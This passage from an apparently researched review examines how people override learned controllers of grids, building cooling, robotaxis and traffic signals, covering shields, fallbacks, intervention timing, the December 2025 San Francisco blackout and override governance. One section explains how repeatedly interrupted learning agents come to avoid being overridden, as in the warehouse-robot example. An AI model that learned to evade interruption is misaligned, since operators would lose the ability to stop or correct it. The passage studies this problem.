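| | Flat policy with shield | 187.6 | 0.89 | Not given |
| | Random safe actions | 102.1 | 0.96 | Not given |
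| Small grid, one line forced out | Flat policy | 50.35 | 1.21 | 0 |
| | Flat policy with shield | 158.0 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| | Two-level policy with shield | 200.0 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Large grid, no retraining | Flat policy | 200.0 | 0.88 | 0 |
| | Shield without the two-level policy | 200.0 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
| | Two-level policy without shield | 200.0 | 0.98 | 0 |
| | Two-level policy with shield | 200.0 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

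The outage test gives the best evidence for the shield. Adding it to the flat policy raised survival from about 50 steps to 158. But the average peak loading was still 1.14, well above the limit the shield was supposed to enforce. A likely reason is that the outage had already overloaded a line and no action on the list could relieve it within one step. Doing nothing is a poor fallback in that situation. Malik describes the safety limit as a "hard invariant", meaning that it always holds, but it did not hold in this test.

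The two-level policy with a shield survived every step of the outage test, and the shield intervened only once in every four runs. Its survival may therefore be due mostly to the policy or to its short list of permitted actions. Malik did not report how the two-level policy performed in this test without a shield, so the results cannot separate the shield's effect from that of the policy and its action list. A variant with a stricter filter in place of the shield also survived all 200 steps, with a peak loading of 0.83 and no interventions.

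Malik then tested the controllers on two grids they had not trained on. On one, the two-level policy with a shield lasted 190.2 steps on average, with no other controller for comparison. On the large grid it survived all 200 steps, but so did every other variant, including the flat policy with no shield. Peak loading there was 0.88 for the flat policy and 0.87 for the full system. Malik presents this transfer as one of the study's most striking findings and writes that flat policies failed on both grids, but the table shows no failure on the large one. The forced outages occurred only on the small grid, so the large-grid test was probably too easy to reveal a difference.

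The manuscript has other signs of haste. It lists 118 buses for the large grid in one place and 59 lines in another, but connecting 118 buses would take at least 117 lines or transformers. It also still contains a drafting note about missing figures. The outage test is worth repeating with a clearer design, and until then the study gives limited support for trusting a shield on a real grid. Malik also acknowledges that a real grid would need a fast and reliable substitute for the simulator the shield depends on.

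### Google's cooling controller

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) gives the clearest account of a learned controller handing control back to ordinary rules in a working building. It describes trials by Google, DeepMind and Trane, a building controls supplier. The controller ran the plant that chills water for cooling at a university campus and at a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

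Every five minutes the controller generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that respected 59 limits on its actions. Ten neural networks then predicted each combination's energy use and its effect on 24 further limits, such as water temperature. The controller discarded combinations that seemed likely to break a limit, with a wider margin where the networks' predictions differed, and usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use. About 5% of the time it tried a less certain but promising option to learn from the result. The building's management system also ran safety checks and could change a command before it reached the equipment.

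The fallback was the plant's existing rule-based program, the Sequence of Operations. This program had full control by default, and the learned controller's recommendations took effect only after an operator flipped a switch. Control returned to the rules automatically if the learned controller broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or found no permissible action. Google's team and Trane could also each disable the learned controller whenever they were uncomfortable with its recommendations. After a manual shutdown, Trane had to flip the switch again before the learned controller could resume.

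Some handbacks came from mistakes in the limits. Facility managers had never had to write their requirements as formulas, and some of the resulting limits contradicted each other, so the controller had no action that satisfied them all. The fallback kept the building cool while people found the error.

The fallback rules also ran the plant every other day for three months at each site, because the researchers alternated daily between the two controllers to compare them fairly. This is much better preparation than an annual drill. The researchers excluded the two hours after each change of control from the comparison, because the previous controller's effects could linger. The learned controller used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other.

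Later evidence is encouraging but limited. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts the trials as two field experiments rather than a lasting rollout. It also does not count Google's data-centre cooling as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source, although Luo and colleagues describe their algorithm as similar to the one used there. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) reports that critics faulted Google's figure of a 40% cut in cooling energy for its lack of peer review and reproducibility. The same paper cites savings of 14 to 21% from a learned controller in a production data centre in 2025.

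Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) finds that operators are increasingly using AI for cooling, but warns that reported savings are hard to compare. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) says learned control of full-scale data centres is still at an early stage and calls for checking actions in real time before they take effect. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) cites work in which correcting a controller's actions after it chose them, combined with training it to imitate existing control, prevented far more overheating than reward penalties did. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) notes that few studies of other buildings show full-scale deployment on commercial equipment.

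### How takeovers affect later learning

The cooling controller retrained every day, at first on data from the rule-based fallback as well as its own. The fallback had produced about ten times as much data as the learned controller, but it had used many of the same settings throughout, so networks trained on its data often ignored the settings and predicted energy use from the weather and other conditions alone. Luo and colleagues eventually trained only on data from periods when the learned controller was in charge.

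Takeovers can also teach a controller to avoid being overridden. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates this with a warehouse robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for fetching a box from outside. Fetching is the better choice without interruptions. But it rains half the time, and a person then shuts the robot down and carries it inside to keep it dry, so it receives no reward. If a trip takes as long as sorting, the average reward for fetching falls to 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors, which the staff did not intend.

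Orseau and Armstrong call a learning method safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, the system ends up choosing actions as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. Whether a method qualifies depends on how it updates its estimates. Q-learning keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the long-run reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$, and after each step moves it towards

$$r_t+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s_{t+1},a'),$$

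where $r_t$ is the reward just received and the second term is the value of the best next action. That term stays the same even if a person forces the robot to do something else next. A related method, Sarsa, uses the value of the action that actually follows, $Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})$, so the interruption enters the estimate and makes going outside look worse. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if it uses an action that its own policy would have chosen in place of the forced one.

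The proof requires the system to ignore the button sometimes early in learning, so that it continues to observe what happens without an interruption. The chance that it obeys approaches certainty only over time. A grid operator could accept this in a simulator but hardly on live equipment. The proof also assumes that the reward is correct. If the reward leaves out something people care about, as Green Light's calculation did in Manchester, a controller that learned nothing from their refusals would repeat the mistake until somebody changed its cost function.

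*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extended the idea to several agents learning at once. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that adjust a policy directly could be made safely interruptible. PPO, which Malik used for the grid, is one of those methods.

Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, address a different distortion in PPO. In their simulations, a recovery controller takes over whenever a walking robot leaves a safe region. Ordinary PPO assumes that the learning policy chose every action in the record, so it gives that policy credit or blame for the recovery controller's work. Their correction is

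$$\nabla_\theta J^{\text{mix}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_{t}\mathbf{1}[s_t\in\mathcal{M}]\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big)\,r(\tau)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters, and $J^{\text{mix}}$ is the average total reward when the two controllers share the task. The term $\mathbf{1}[s_t\in\mathcal{M}]$ is 1 when the learning policy is in charge and 0 during a recovery, so only the policy's own choices count towards the adjustment. The total reward $r(\tau)$ still covers the whole run. The full method also trains the policy to imitate only the recoveries that succeeded.

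Across three simulated robots, the method led to 255, 43 and 21 times fewer falls in training than ordinary PPO. But the recovery controllers had to learn too, and counting the falls from their training reduces the figures to 21.3, 2.0 and 2.8. In tests on another robot, poor recovery controllers led to about three times as many falls as having none and prevented the robot from learning its task. Daneshmand and colleagues recommend measuring how often a recovery controller succeeds before using it in training, which would be sensible for a grid or a drone as well.

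Their method still gives a controller a reason to avoid takeovers, because the robots earn no task reward during a recovery. That is useful when the trigger is an approaching fall, but with a human override it could reproduce the warehouse robot's problem. The mathematics also assumes that takeovers happen in a fixed set of states, which would not cover an operator who acts on a phone call about a damaged insulator. Developers who retrain a controller on its operating records therefore need to know which takeovers were automatic, which came from people, and why each person stepped in.

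## Whether a person can intervene in time

Every override takes time. A person has to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, choose a response and carry it out. An override can prevent harm only if

$$t_{\text{notice}}+t_{\text{diagnose}}+t_{\text{decide}}+t_{\text{act}}<t_{\text{harm}}.$$

Here $t_{\text{harm}}$ is the time between the start of a fault and the harm it causes, and $t_{\text{act}}$ includes the time a remedy needs to take effect. In the substation example, the field crew phoned 35 minutes before it had to disconnect line C. The operator spent 10 minutes checking the calculation and the power station needed 20 minutes to change its output, which left 5 minutes to spare. If the message had reached the control room six minutes later, the override would have taken effect too late, even though no person or device had failed.

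### How much time different faults allow

When a large power station fails, the grid's frequency begins to fall at once, and automatic reserves have to respond within seconds. Nobody in a control room can complete all four steps that quickly. Operators can have several minutes before protection equipment disconnects an overloaded line. A badly timed traffic signal takes some minutes to cause a long queue. Flood gate operators usually have hours, since forecasters can see a storm surge coming.

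When a line is overloaded, diagnosing the problem and deciding what to do can use up much of the time available to intervene. Mussi and colleagues describe grid engineers who try out remedies by hand and check them in a simulation, with little help from automated assistants. TenneT's fixed shortlist of plans should shorten these steps because the operators already know the plans.

A controller's recent actions can also delay an override, because some grid equipment needs a cooldown period before it can switch again. If a busbar coupler needs 15 minutes between operations and the controller opened it five minutes ago, an operator who wants to close it has to wait another ten minutes, however quickly they made the decision. Operators need to see this delay on their screens.

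When a fault develops too fast for a person to respond, people can still make decisions in advance. According to Mussi and colleagues, grid operators act preventively when they can foresee a problem, when the remedy is slow or when the risk is high. Deadlines also vary on railways, where an accident often calls for a decision within minutes but rerouting trains around a temporary obstruction may allow a few hours. In the most automated arrangement that railway operators are exploring, a program reschedules trains itself while supervisors adjust its priorities and delay thresholds. This lets supervisors influence many decisions, but they may not be able to correct an individual bad one before it takes effect.

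### Practice and the moment of takeover

All four steps take longer for someone who is out of practice. *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors* (Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge for the irony that some of automation's unintended consequences come from the presence of a human. An operator who is there in case the automation fails spends most shifts not running the process, so their skill can fade. They then need that skill in unusual conditions that the automation could not handle.

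An operator's trust in the automation also affects when they intervene. Too much trust may make them notice a fault late, and too little may make them take over when nothing is wrong. Mascherona and colleagues list both as causes of unsafe takeovers, along with poor training, distraction and displays that present information badly.

The takeover itself can cause an accident. At the Arkansas Nuclear One power station in 2010, the transfer of control rods from automatic to manual operation remained incomplete, and the reactor's power rose rapidly within about 40 seconds. If an operator in that position needed 10 seconds to notice the rise, 20 to realise that the transfer was incomplete and 15 to correct it, the correction would take 45 seconds and come after the power had peaked.

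Mascherona and colleagues used a hazard analysis method that looks for unsafe commands as well as broken parts, and applied it to transfers of control between a person and an AI system. They found many ways for a transfer to go wrong:

- The person takes over too late, or starts and does not finish.
- The person takes over before understanding the current state of the process.
- The machine asks for help only after the process has entered a phase that the person was supposed to control.
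- The person hands control back while the warning signs are still present.
- The machine does not step in when the person has become incapacitated.

The analysis also treats it as unsafe for a person to demand control during a phase that only the machine can handle. In the Simplex experiment, for example, the controllers balancing the pendulum act every 4 milliseconds, so a person who took over in the middle of a recovery would almost certainly let it fall. For some processes, it is therefore unsafe to let a human take direct control at any moment, and the person should only be able to order a switch to another automatic mode.

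This analysis of reactor designs did not test operators. It shows what can go wrong, but not how often or how quickly operators lose their skills. Mussi and colleagues want AI systems that preserve human skills and let people and machines learn from each other, but they find few real examples. Until more exist, the simplest remedy is probably for control rooms to schedule regular shifts in which operators run the process manually, much as Google's cooling trials regularly ran the fallback program.

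### When many requests arrive together

A support centre may serve hundreds of machines. Each request for help then waits until somebody is free, and the wait uses up some of the time available to prevent harm. Suppose ten assistants support a fleet of driverless cars, and each request takes half a minute to answer. Together they can answer 20 requests a minute. On a normal evening five requests arrive each minute, and nearly every car gets an answer immediately.

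Then a storm raises the rate to 30 requests a minute. If the fleet is so large that the waiting cars hardly reduce the flow of new requests, the backlog grows by ten a minute. After four minutes, 40 cars are waiting, and the next car to request help will wait two minutes. After ten minutes, the wait for a new request is five minutes, even though the assistants are as quick and careful as they were before the storm.

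In general, $n$ people who each need $s$ minutes per request can answer $n/s$ requests a minute. Above that rate, the wait keeps growing until demand falls. Handling the storm without a growing backlog would take at least 15 assistants, who would be idle five-sixths of the time on a normal evening. The company could instead change the cars to ask half as many questions, which would cut the rate to 15 a minute, which the original ten people could handle.

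Operators have limited attention, and designers determine how it is used when they choose which decisions a machine refers to them. Staffing for average demand works if machines need intervention independently of one another, but not when one event affects them all, which is also when a slow answer is likely to do the most harm.

### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut off power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to cross. The taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in the city that day, but requests for confirmation rose so sharply that a backlog formed, and some cars waited at junctions and added to the congestion.

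Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the company's remote assistants do not drive the cars or watch them continuously. They respond when a car sends a request, and its driving system can accept or reject their advice. The connection takes about a quarter of a second or less in each direction, so almost all of a long delay comes from waiting for a person. In February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43.

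Two filings with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services, give a fuller account of the day. Waymo (2026) filed its answers on 30 January. Two weeks later, SFMTA filed *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) on behalf of the city's transport, fire, police and emergency departments.

| Time | Waymo's account | San Francisco's account |
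|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | First dark signals; no notable problems in the first hours | |
| 14:20 | | Firefighters reach the substation, find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it |
| 15:00 | Cars start returning to depots because of power cuts at Waymo's own sites | Around this time, dispatchers start calling Waymo's hotline for emergency services |
| 17:00 | Confirmation requests rise well above normal | |
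| 17:28 | | Staff ask Waymo to move a car that is blocking an ambulance |
| 17:32 | | The city tells driverless car companies to avoid the area around a fire |
| 17:53 | | A dispatcher is still on hold about a car blocking a fire crew on its way there |
| 17:55 | Waymo suspends its taxi service | Staff call again about the ambulance |
| 18:00–20:00 | | The largest number of incident reports arrives |

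The ambulance crew could see the car in front of them and knew it had to move, so noticing, diagnosing and deciding took almost no time. Acting was delayed because they depended on the company to move the car. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.

According to SFMTA, firefighters blocked by a driverless car first try hand signals, then speak to the company through the car's external speaker and microphone. If the company cannot move the car remotely, it may release control so that a firefighter can drive it away. Each step takes time, and most depend on the company's staff being available.

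City dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline between about 15:00 and 20:00, totaling two hours and 36 minutes. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold, and the mayor eventually contacted Waymo directly. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo later told city supervisors that the surge in requests had delayed both its assistants and its answers on the hotline. Dispatchers therefore had trouble requesting overrides during the same event that made them necessary.

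A similar problem had occurred on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls to the same hotline, totalling 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. Waymo acted only after the mayor sent a text message.

Suspending service did not clear the streets at once, probably because cars still had to get through the same congested junctions to park or reach a depot. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre at Stanford's law school, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so somebody might have had to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if each assistant deals with one car at a time and nobody is responsible for the whole jam.

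### What the figures leave out

Waymo reported that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 23:00. They had 1,593 of what the Commission calls "stoppage events", in which a car stands still for at least two minutes and cannot proceed without outside help. SFCTA writes of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it appears to have counted each stop as a separate car, though one car could stop several times.

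In over 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in the rest, which SFCTA puts at 63 or more. The 96% figure does not account for how long each stop lasted, so a car that blocked a street for half an hour and then drove on would count towards it. Waymo also warned that the total includes stops caused by ordinary traffic and other drivers, so it overstates how many stops the dark signals caused. Without the duration, place and cause of each stop, nobody outside the company can tell how much harm the backlog did.

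The city's evidence is independent but incomplete. SFMTA identified 42 incidents with driverless cars between 14:00 and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, Waymo cars blocked public transport, delaying one transit vehicle by 41 minutes. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved, while the city had records of at least four. SFMTA considers its numbers too low because staff put responding to the emergency ahead of recording incidents. Emergency call operators received about 40% more calls than on an average day, most of them unrelated to driverless cars.

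Even these figures took some time to appear. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that on 9 January Waymo's representative refused to give the Commission the number of stalled cars or a timeline, citing trade secrets. Three weeks later, the company disclosed the number of stops and an outline of the day's events, but not how many cars had stalled. At a city hearing on 2 March, it apologised for the disruption but again declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic.

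### Changes since the power cut

Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of confirmation requests its cars send. It can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more information and lets them cross dark junctions with fewer requests. An internal alert also warns staff when requests suddenly increase. In the example with ten assistants, an alert at the start of the storm would come before a long wait developed. In San Francisco, nearly an hour passed between the surge and the suspension of service.

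These changes are sensible and address the cause of the backlog better than a modest increase in staff would. But they remove a human check in some of the cases for which Waymo introduced it. The company described the confirmations as a precaution from its early deployment, and says its cars handled the vast majority of dark signals successfully. Waymo has not published how often an assistant told a car to wait when it would otherwise have crossed. That figure would show how much safety the check provided.

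Other proposals aim to ensure that enough people are available to intervene. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, calls for federal regulation of remote operations and for backup centres in case of a catastrophic failure. A report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office (2026) found "a patchwork of safety practices across the industry" and little openness from companies about their remote assistants.

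New California rules require autonomous vehicle companies to respond to calls from emergency workers within 30 seconds, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). When officials declare an emergency zone, a company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave. The rules also require access to a manual override in the vehicle and set standards for remote staff. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted new autonomous vehicle regulations*.

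A 30-second limit would have prevented the 53-minute call, but it covers only the first contact. A company could answer at once and still take half an hour to move the car. The two-minute limit has a similar gap, because a car stuck in traffic may be unable to follow the order to leave. A limit on the time until the street is clear would be closer to what an ambulance crew needs, although a company could not always meet it in a general traffic jam.

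Three days after the provisions took effect, Waymo cars contributed to gridlock during San Francisco's Fourth of July celebrations, which drew more than 100,000 people. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) quotes a letter in which Mayor Daniel Lurie cites reports that manual overrides for emergency workers "did not work as designed". Lurie asked the state to require a working override system and proof that the cars can handle large incidents. Some residents wanted the cars off the streets during such events. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, accepted this as a short-term measure in some situations but opposed it as a permanent one because people who work at night still need to get home.

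San Francisco had also asked the California Public Utilities Commission to make emergency planning an early priority. The city wanted companies to write plans suited to the size of their fleets, consult it about them and test them in joint exercises. The commission's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposal published in September, instead covers exemptions, permits, operating conditions, airports and purpose-built vehicles. The proceeding remains open.

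Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that several Waymo cars got stuck on flooded streets during a storm in November 2026 and caused traffic jams, and that the company paused its service again. A system that recognises blackouts evidently does not prepare a fleet for every event that affects many cars at once, so Waymo still needs enough people to deal with the next unfamiliar one.

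### When human supervision costs more

Supervisors cost money even when nothing goes wrong, which gives a company a reason to employ few of them. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) models this choice. At each moment, either a person directs a project with help from an AI system or the AI works alone. Human control is more reliable but more expensive, and each handover adds to the expense. A learned policy decides when to switch and, while the person is in charge, how much effort to spend on checking.

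The model assumes that mistakes lead to more mistakes. It has two types of incident, false beliefs about the project and wrong actions. In the simulation, type $j$ occurs at the rate

$$\lambda^j_t=\mu_j+(1-e_t)\,H^j_t.$$

The baseline $\mu_j$ is the incident rate when there have been no earlier incidents. $H^j_t$ is the additional rate due to past incidents, which fades over time. The checking effort $e_t$ runs from 0 to 1. Full effort stops past incidents from causing new ones but cannot prevent baseline incidents.

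Yan and colleagues found some support for this clustering in records of AI agents at work. Statistical models that included earlier incidents predicted later ones better than models that left them out. They compared the models on two datasets, one of 78 coding sessions with 52 incidents and one of benchmark runs with about 9,000 decisions. They call these analyses exploratory. Neither dataset covers physical infrastructure, and neither analysis tests whether human checking has the effect that the model assumes.

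They then trained a separate policy for each of several values of the fixed cost of human control, and ran each policy 4,096 times from each of the two starting points. Each run lasts eight units of time, and a burst is at least three incidents within one unit.

| Starts with | Cost of human control, relative to baseline | Time under human control | Incidents per run | Runs with a burst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
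| AI | 0.75 | 76.0% | 5.05 | 36.7% |
| | 1 | 46.4% | 5.40 | 45.9% |
| | 1.25 | 13.7% | 6.20 | 57.4% |
| Human | 0.75 | 99.6% | 4.93 | 33.5% |
| | 1 | 58.4% | 5.28 | 43.4% |
| | 1.25 | 19.1% | 6.13 | 56.5% |

Supervision cannot prevent most incidents in the simulation. The two baseline rates add up to 0.6 per unit of time, which gives 4.8 incidents per run however carefully the person checks. Supervision can affect only the remainder, which grows more than fivefold, from about 0.25 to 1.4, as the total rises from 5.05 to 6.20. When people's time is expensive, they check harder during the little time they have, but this does not make up for their absence.

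The policy is designed to balance incidents against the cost of supervision, so it is working as intended when it lets incidents increase. A company would make the same trade if it counted the wages of remote assistants but not the harm caused by a late ambulance. Because the parameters are invented, the figures show only the direction of the effect under the model's assumptions, and a grid operator or taxi company cannot use them to decide how many people to employ.

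When the researchers tripled the effect of past mistakes on the chance of new ones, from 0.5 to 1.5 times the baseline, human control rose from 0.9% to 73.6% of the time in runs that began with the AI in control. Incidents fell from 5.59 to 5.13 because the policy increased supervision in response to the greater danger. A low number of incidents may therefore reflect heavy supervision of a risky controller, and cutting that supervision because of the good record could make matters much worse.

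Higher handover penalties tend to keep whoever is in charge in place. Doubling the penalty raised the share of time under human control from 58.4% to 82.5% in runs that began with a person in charge, but lowered it slightly, from 46.4% to 43.0%, in runs that began with the AI. Who has control when a storm begins therefore matters a great deal if takeovers are difficult.

The model leaves out much of what makes takeovers difficult in practice. It includes a fee for a takeover, but assumes that supervisors learn of every incident at once and that the person taking over is effective immediately, with no loss of skill and no time needed to understand the situation. However, the policy sets only how likely a switch is, not its exact moment. At the highest permitted rate, a takeover takes a quarter of a time unit on average, and about one in seven takes more than half a unit. Yan and colleagues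 therefore state that the model does not represent an emergency stop, and that critical incidents may need an immediate override outside it. They also expect that delays in detection would let more incidents accumulate before a takeover, which could make it worthwhile to keep people in control for longer.

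## Who may order an override, and on what evidence

During San Francisco's power cut, city staff could see which driverless cars were in the way, but they usually had to ask Waymo to move them. An override rule has to specify who can give an order and what evidence they need. The order may come too late if the rule requires too much evidence, but if it requires too little, people may stop a controller that is working well or use an override to shift a burden onto somebody else.

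The Right-to-Override, which Mushkani proposed in September 2025, gives part of this authority to people outside the organisation that runs the controller. It covers building heating and cooling, electricity and traffic signals. Mushkani argues that existing laws and standards call for human oversight but do not fully specify which outsiders may interrupt a system, what evidence they need, or what counts as a safe state.

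### Three levels of authority

| Level | Who decides | Grounds | Longest duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator stop | The engineer on duty | Immediate risk to safety or to the system's integrity | 4 hours |
| Municipal pause | A designated city official | Fairness, accessibility or service quality has passed an agreed threshold | 72 hours |
| Civic board hold | A standing board that includes community representatives | Material, persistent or systemic harm | 30 days |

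Any resident may request an override, but only the official or the board can order the two longer ones. To do so, they must cite a measurement that has passed its threshold. An engineer may act before the evidence is complete if immediate harm is plausible. A board hold also requires a public notice and a plan to fix the problem.

Four monitors supply the measurements. Mushkani gives default thresholds as illustrations and expects each city to set its own:

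- The disparity ratio compares the harm to a designated group with the harm to everyone else, after allowing for the groups' different sizes. The threshold is 1.2.
- The predicted hazard rate has a threshold of 0.0001 per hour, or one hazard in about 14 months of continuous operation.
- Accessibility downtime has a threshold of 30 minutes in 24 hours for the designated group.
- A service-quality index has a minimum that depends on the service.

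A city could not check a hazard rate that low by watching the system for a few weeks, so this monitor depends on a model's prediction. The other three monitors rely on things people can observe.

The software applies the thresholds in a fixed sequence:

1. The controller proposes an action, and the software calculates the monitors.
2. If every monitor is within its bound, the action goes ahead.
3. If any monitor is outside its bound, the software looks up which of the three levels applies.
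4. It logs the evidence, notifies the people concerned and applies the fallback state for that level.
5. It starts the timer and opens a review.

Nobody makes a decision in this sequence, although the policy text requires the official or the board to decide on the longer overrides. As written, the algorithm works more like a slow shield than a human override. A city would have to choose whether the official or the software acts first. Waiting for the official lets the harm continue until they decide, while letting the software act first means the official can only confirm or cancel a change that has already affected people.

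The software may apply only fallbacks that engineers have already tested. For electricity, these are rotating power cuts with a cap on disparity, and a dispatch without machine learning that exempts clinics and lifts from cuts. An occupied building stays between 20 and 24°C, with carbon dioxide below 1,000 parts per million. Traffic signals return to a fixed-time plan with a walk phase in every cycle and bus priority on chosen routes.

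Mushkani adds a review procedure called the Deliberative Audit Method. Before deployment, the city and the operator agree on roles, fallbacks and which services need protection. They use past records and maps to work out whom the controller's decisions would affect, run the controller in shadow mode, and rehearse an override with community organisations. A worksheet records dissent as well as agreement, and the city can approve the system for a limited time. After an incident, reviewers record which monitor crossed its bound, which fallback followed and how long it lasted, who suffered, and what caused the problem. They do not blame individuals, but they track each repair until it is complete.

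### Calculating the disparity ratio

Mushkani tested the disparity monitor in a simulated electricity shortage lasting one day. Group A consists of protected customers with medical or accessibility needs, and group B of everyone else. If $h$ is the energy that a group needed but did not receive and $b$ is its total demand, then $h/b$ is the share it lost. The disparity ratio divides one share by the other:

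$$D=\frac{h_A/b_A}{h_B/b_B}=\frac{h_A}{h_B}\times\frac{b_B}{b_A}.$$

A ratio of 1 means that both groups lost the same share. The simulation gave these results, in megawatt-hours:

| Rule | Total unserved | Group A | Group B | Disparity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original controller | 76.51 | 49.72 | 26.78 | 5.61 |
| With override | 76.51 | 14.22 | 62.29 | 0.69 |

The results do not include the groups' demand, but we can infer from the formula how the two compare. In the first row, 49.72 divided by 26.78 is 1.857, so the ratio can be 5.61 only if group B's demand is about 3.02 times group A's. The second row is consistent with this, since 14.22 divided by 62.29 is 0.228, and multiplying by 3.02 gives 0.69.

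Group A therefore accounts for about a quarter of demand, and would have lost 19 megawatt-hours if both groups had been cut by the same percentage. It lost only 14.22 under the fallback, which therefore favoured the protected customers. Group B, which is everyone else, lost a share of its demand 1.45 times as large as group A's. That would exceed the monitor's threshold of 1.2 if the monitor also checked for disproportionate losses in group B. Favouring group A may be right when a power cut could stop somebody's medical equipment, but a city should make that choice openly, because group B's losses more than doubled.

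The ratio also does not reflect the size of the losses. If group A loses 0.012% of its energy and group B loses 0.010%, the ratio is 1.2 and the override begins, although hardly anyone would notice either loss. Requiring a minimum amount of harm as well would prevent such false alarms.

### What the simulations test

In the building simulation, older people use a community centre until 22:00, but the heating schedule lowers the temperature from 20:00. Staff tell the system that the building is still occupied. This removes two hours of discomfort on a cold day and uses an extra 77 kilowatt-hours, about 1% more.

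The traffic simulation covers a grid of 16 junctions. The override begins if the median pedestrian wait near sensitive sites exceeds 60 seconds or if buses become too irregular.

| Measure | Original controller | With override |
|---|---|---|
| Median pedestrian wait | 90.4 seconds | 55.9 seconds |
| Mean pedestrian wait | 102.8 seconds | 54.6 seconds |
| Mean vehicle delay | 48.2 seconds | 54.2 seconds |
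| Mean deviation from the planned gap between buses | 1.59 minutes | 0.87 minutes |

The improvements are large and the drawbacks modest, but this is weak evidence for giving people the authority to override. All the data are synthetic. In the power simulation, the original controller minimised a weighted cost that disadvantaged protected customers, so a rule with a cap on disparity was bound to look better. Mushkani also held total power cuts constant, so the result cannot show whether a fairer rule would require more cuts.

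In the power and traffic cases, a threshold triggered the fallback, and nobody had to notice a problem or judge whether an override would help, so the gains come from replacing one rule with another. In the traffic case, the fixed-time plan saves the average pedestrian 48.2 seconds and delays the average vehicle by 6 seconds. It therefore saves time overall if there is more than one pedestrian for every eight vehicles, even without counting bus passengers. A city with that many pedestrians should probably change the controller's cost function or keep the fixed-time plan, because repeated overrides would not fix the underlying problem.

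The pedestrian figures also seem inconsistent with the described fallback, which limits a red signal for pedestrians to 60 seconds. Someone who reaches a single crossing at a random moment should wait at most 30 seconds on average. The reported mean of 54.6 seconds may be a total over several crossings, or the simulation may not have enforced the limit.

The median wait under the fallback is only just below the 60 seconds that triggers it. If the original controller resumed as soon as the wait fell below 60 seconds, control could keep switching between the two. A gap between the threshold for triggering the fallback and the threshold for ending it, as in the pendulum experiment, would prevent this, but Mushkani sets maximum durations and no conditions for an earlier return.

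The building case is closest to a real override, because staff have information that the controller lacks. Even there, the controller would have kept the heating on if the calendar had been correct. To test human judgement, researchers could give officials a mix of real and false alarms in a simulator and compare their decisions with the automatic rule's.

Mushkani consulted people who would have to use the system. Municipal staff and organisations representing older people, disabled people and tenants in subsidised housing helped to choose the monitors and rehearsed escalation. Their involvement makes the procedure more credible than the simulations alone would, but they supplied no operating records and did not endorse any of the thresholds.

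### A guarantee that needs another condition

Mushkani also gives a short proof that the fallback limits disparity. Suppose that in every time step $t$, the share that group A loses is at most $\tau$ times the share that group B loses, where $\tau$ is the cap of 1.2:

$$\frac{h_{A,t}}{b_{A,t}}\le\tau\,\frac{h_{B,t}}{b_{B,t}}.$$

According to the lemma, the same limit then applies to the total losses over any period in which the fallback is active. This is true if group B's demand is always the same multiple $k$ of group A's, so that $b_{B,t}=k\,b_{A,t}$. Multiplying both sides by $b_{A,t}$ then gives $h_{A,t}\le(\tau/k)\,h_{B,t}$. The next step is to add up all the time steps and divide by group A's total demand, which is $1/k$ of group B's:

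$$\frac{\sum_t h_{A,t}}{\sum_t b_{A,t}}\le\frac{(\tau/k)\sum_t h_{B,t}}{(1/k)\sum_t b_{B,t}}=\tau\,\frac{\sum_t h_{B,t}}{\sum_t b_{B,t}}.$$

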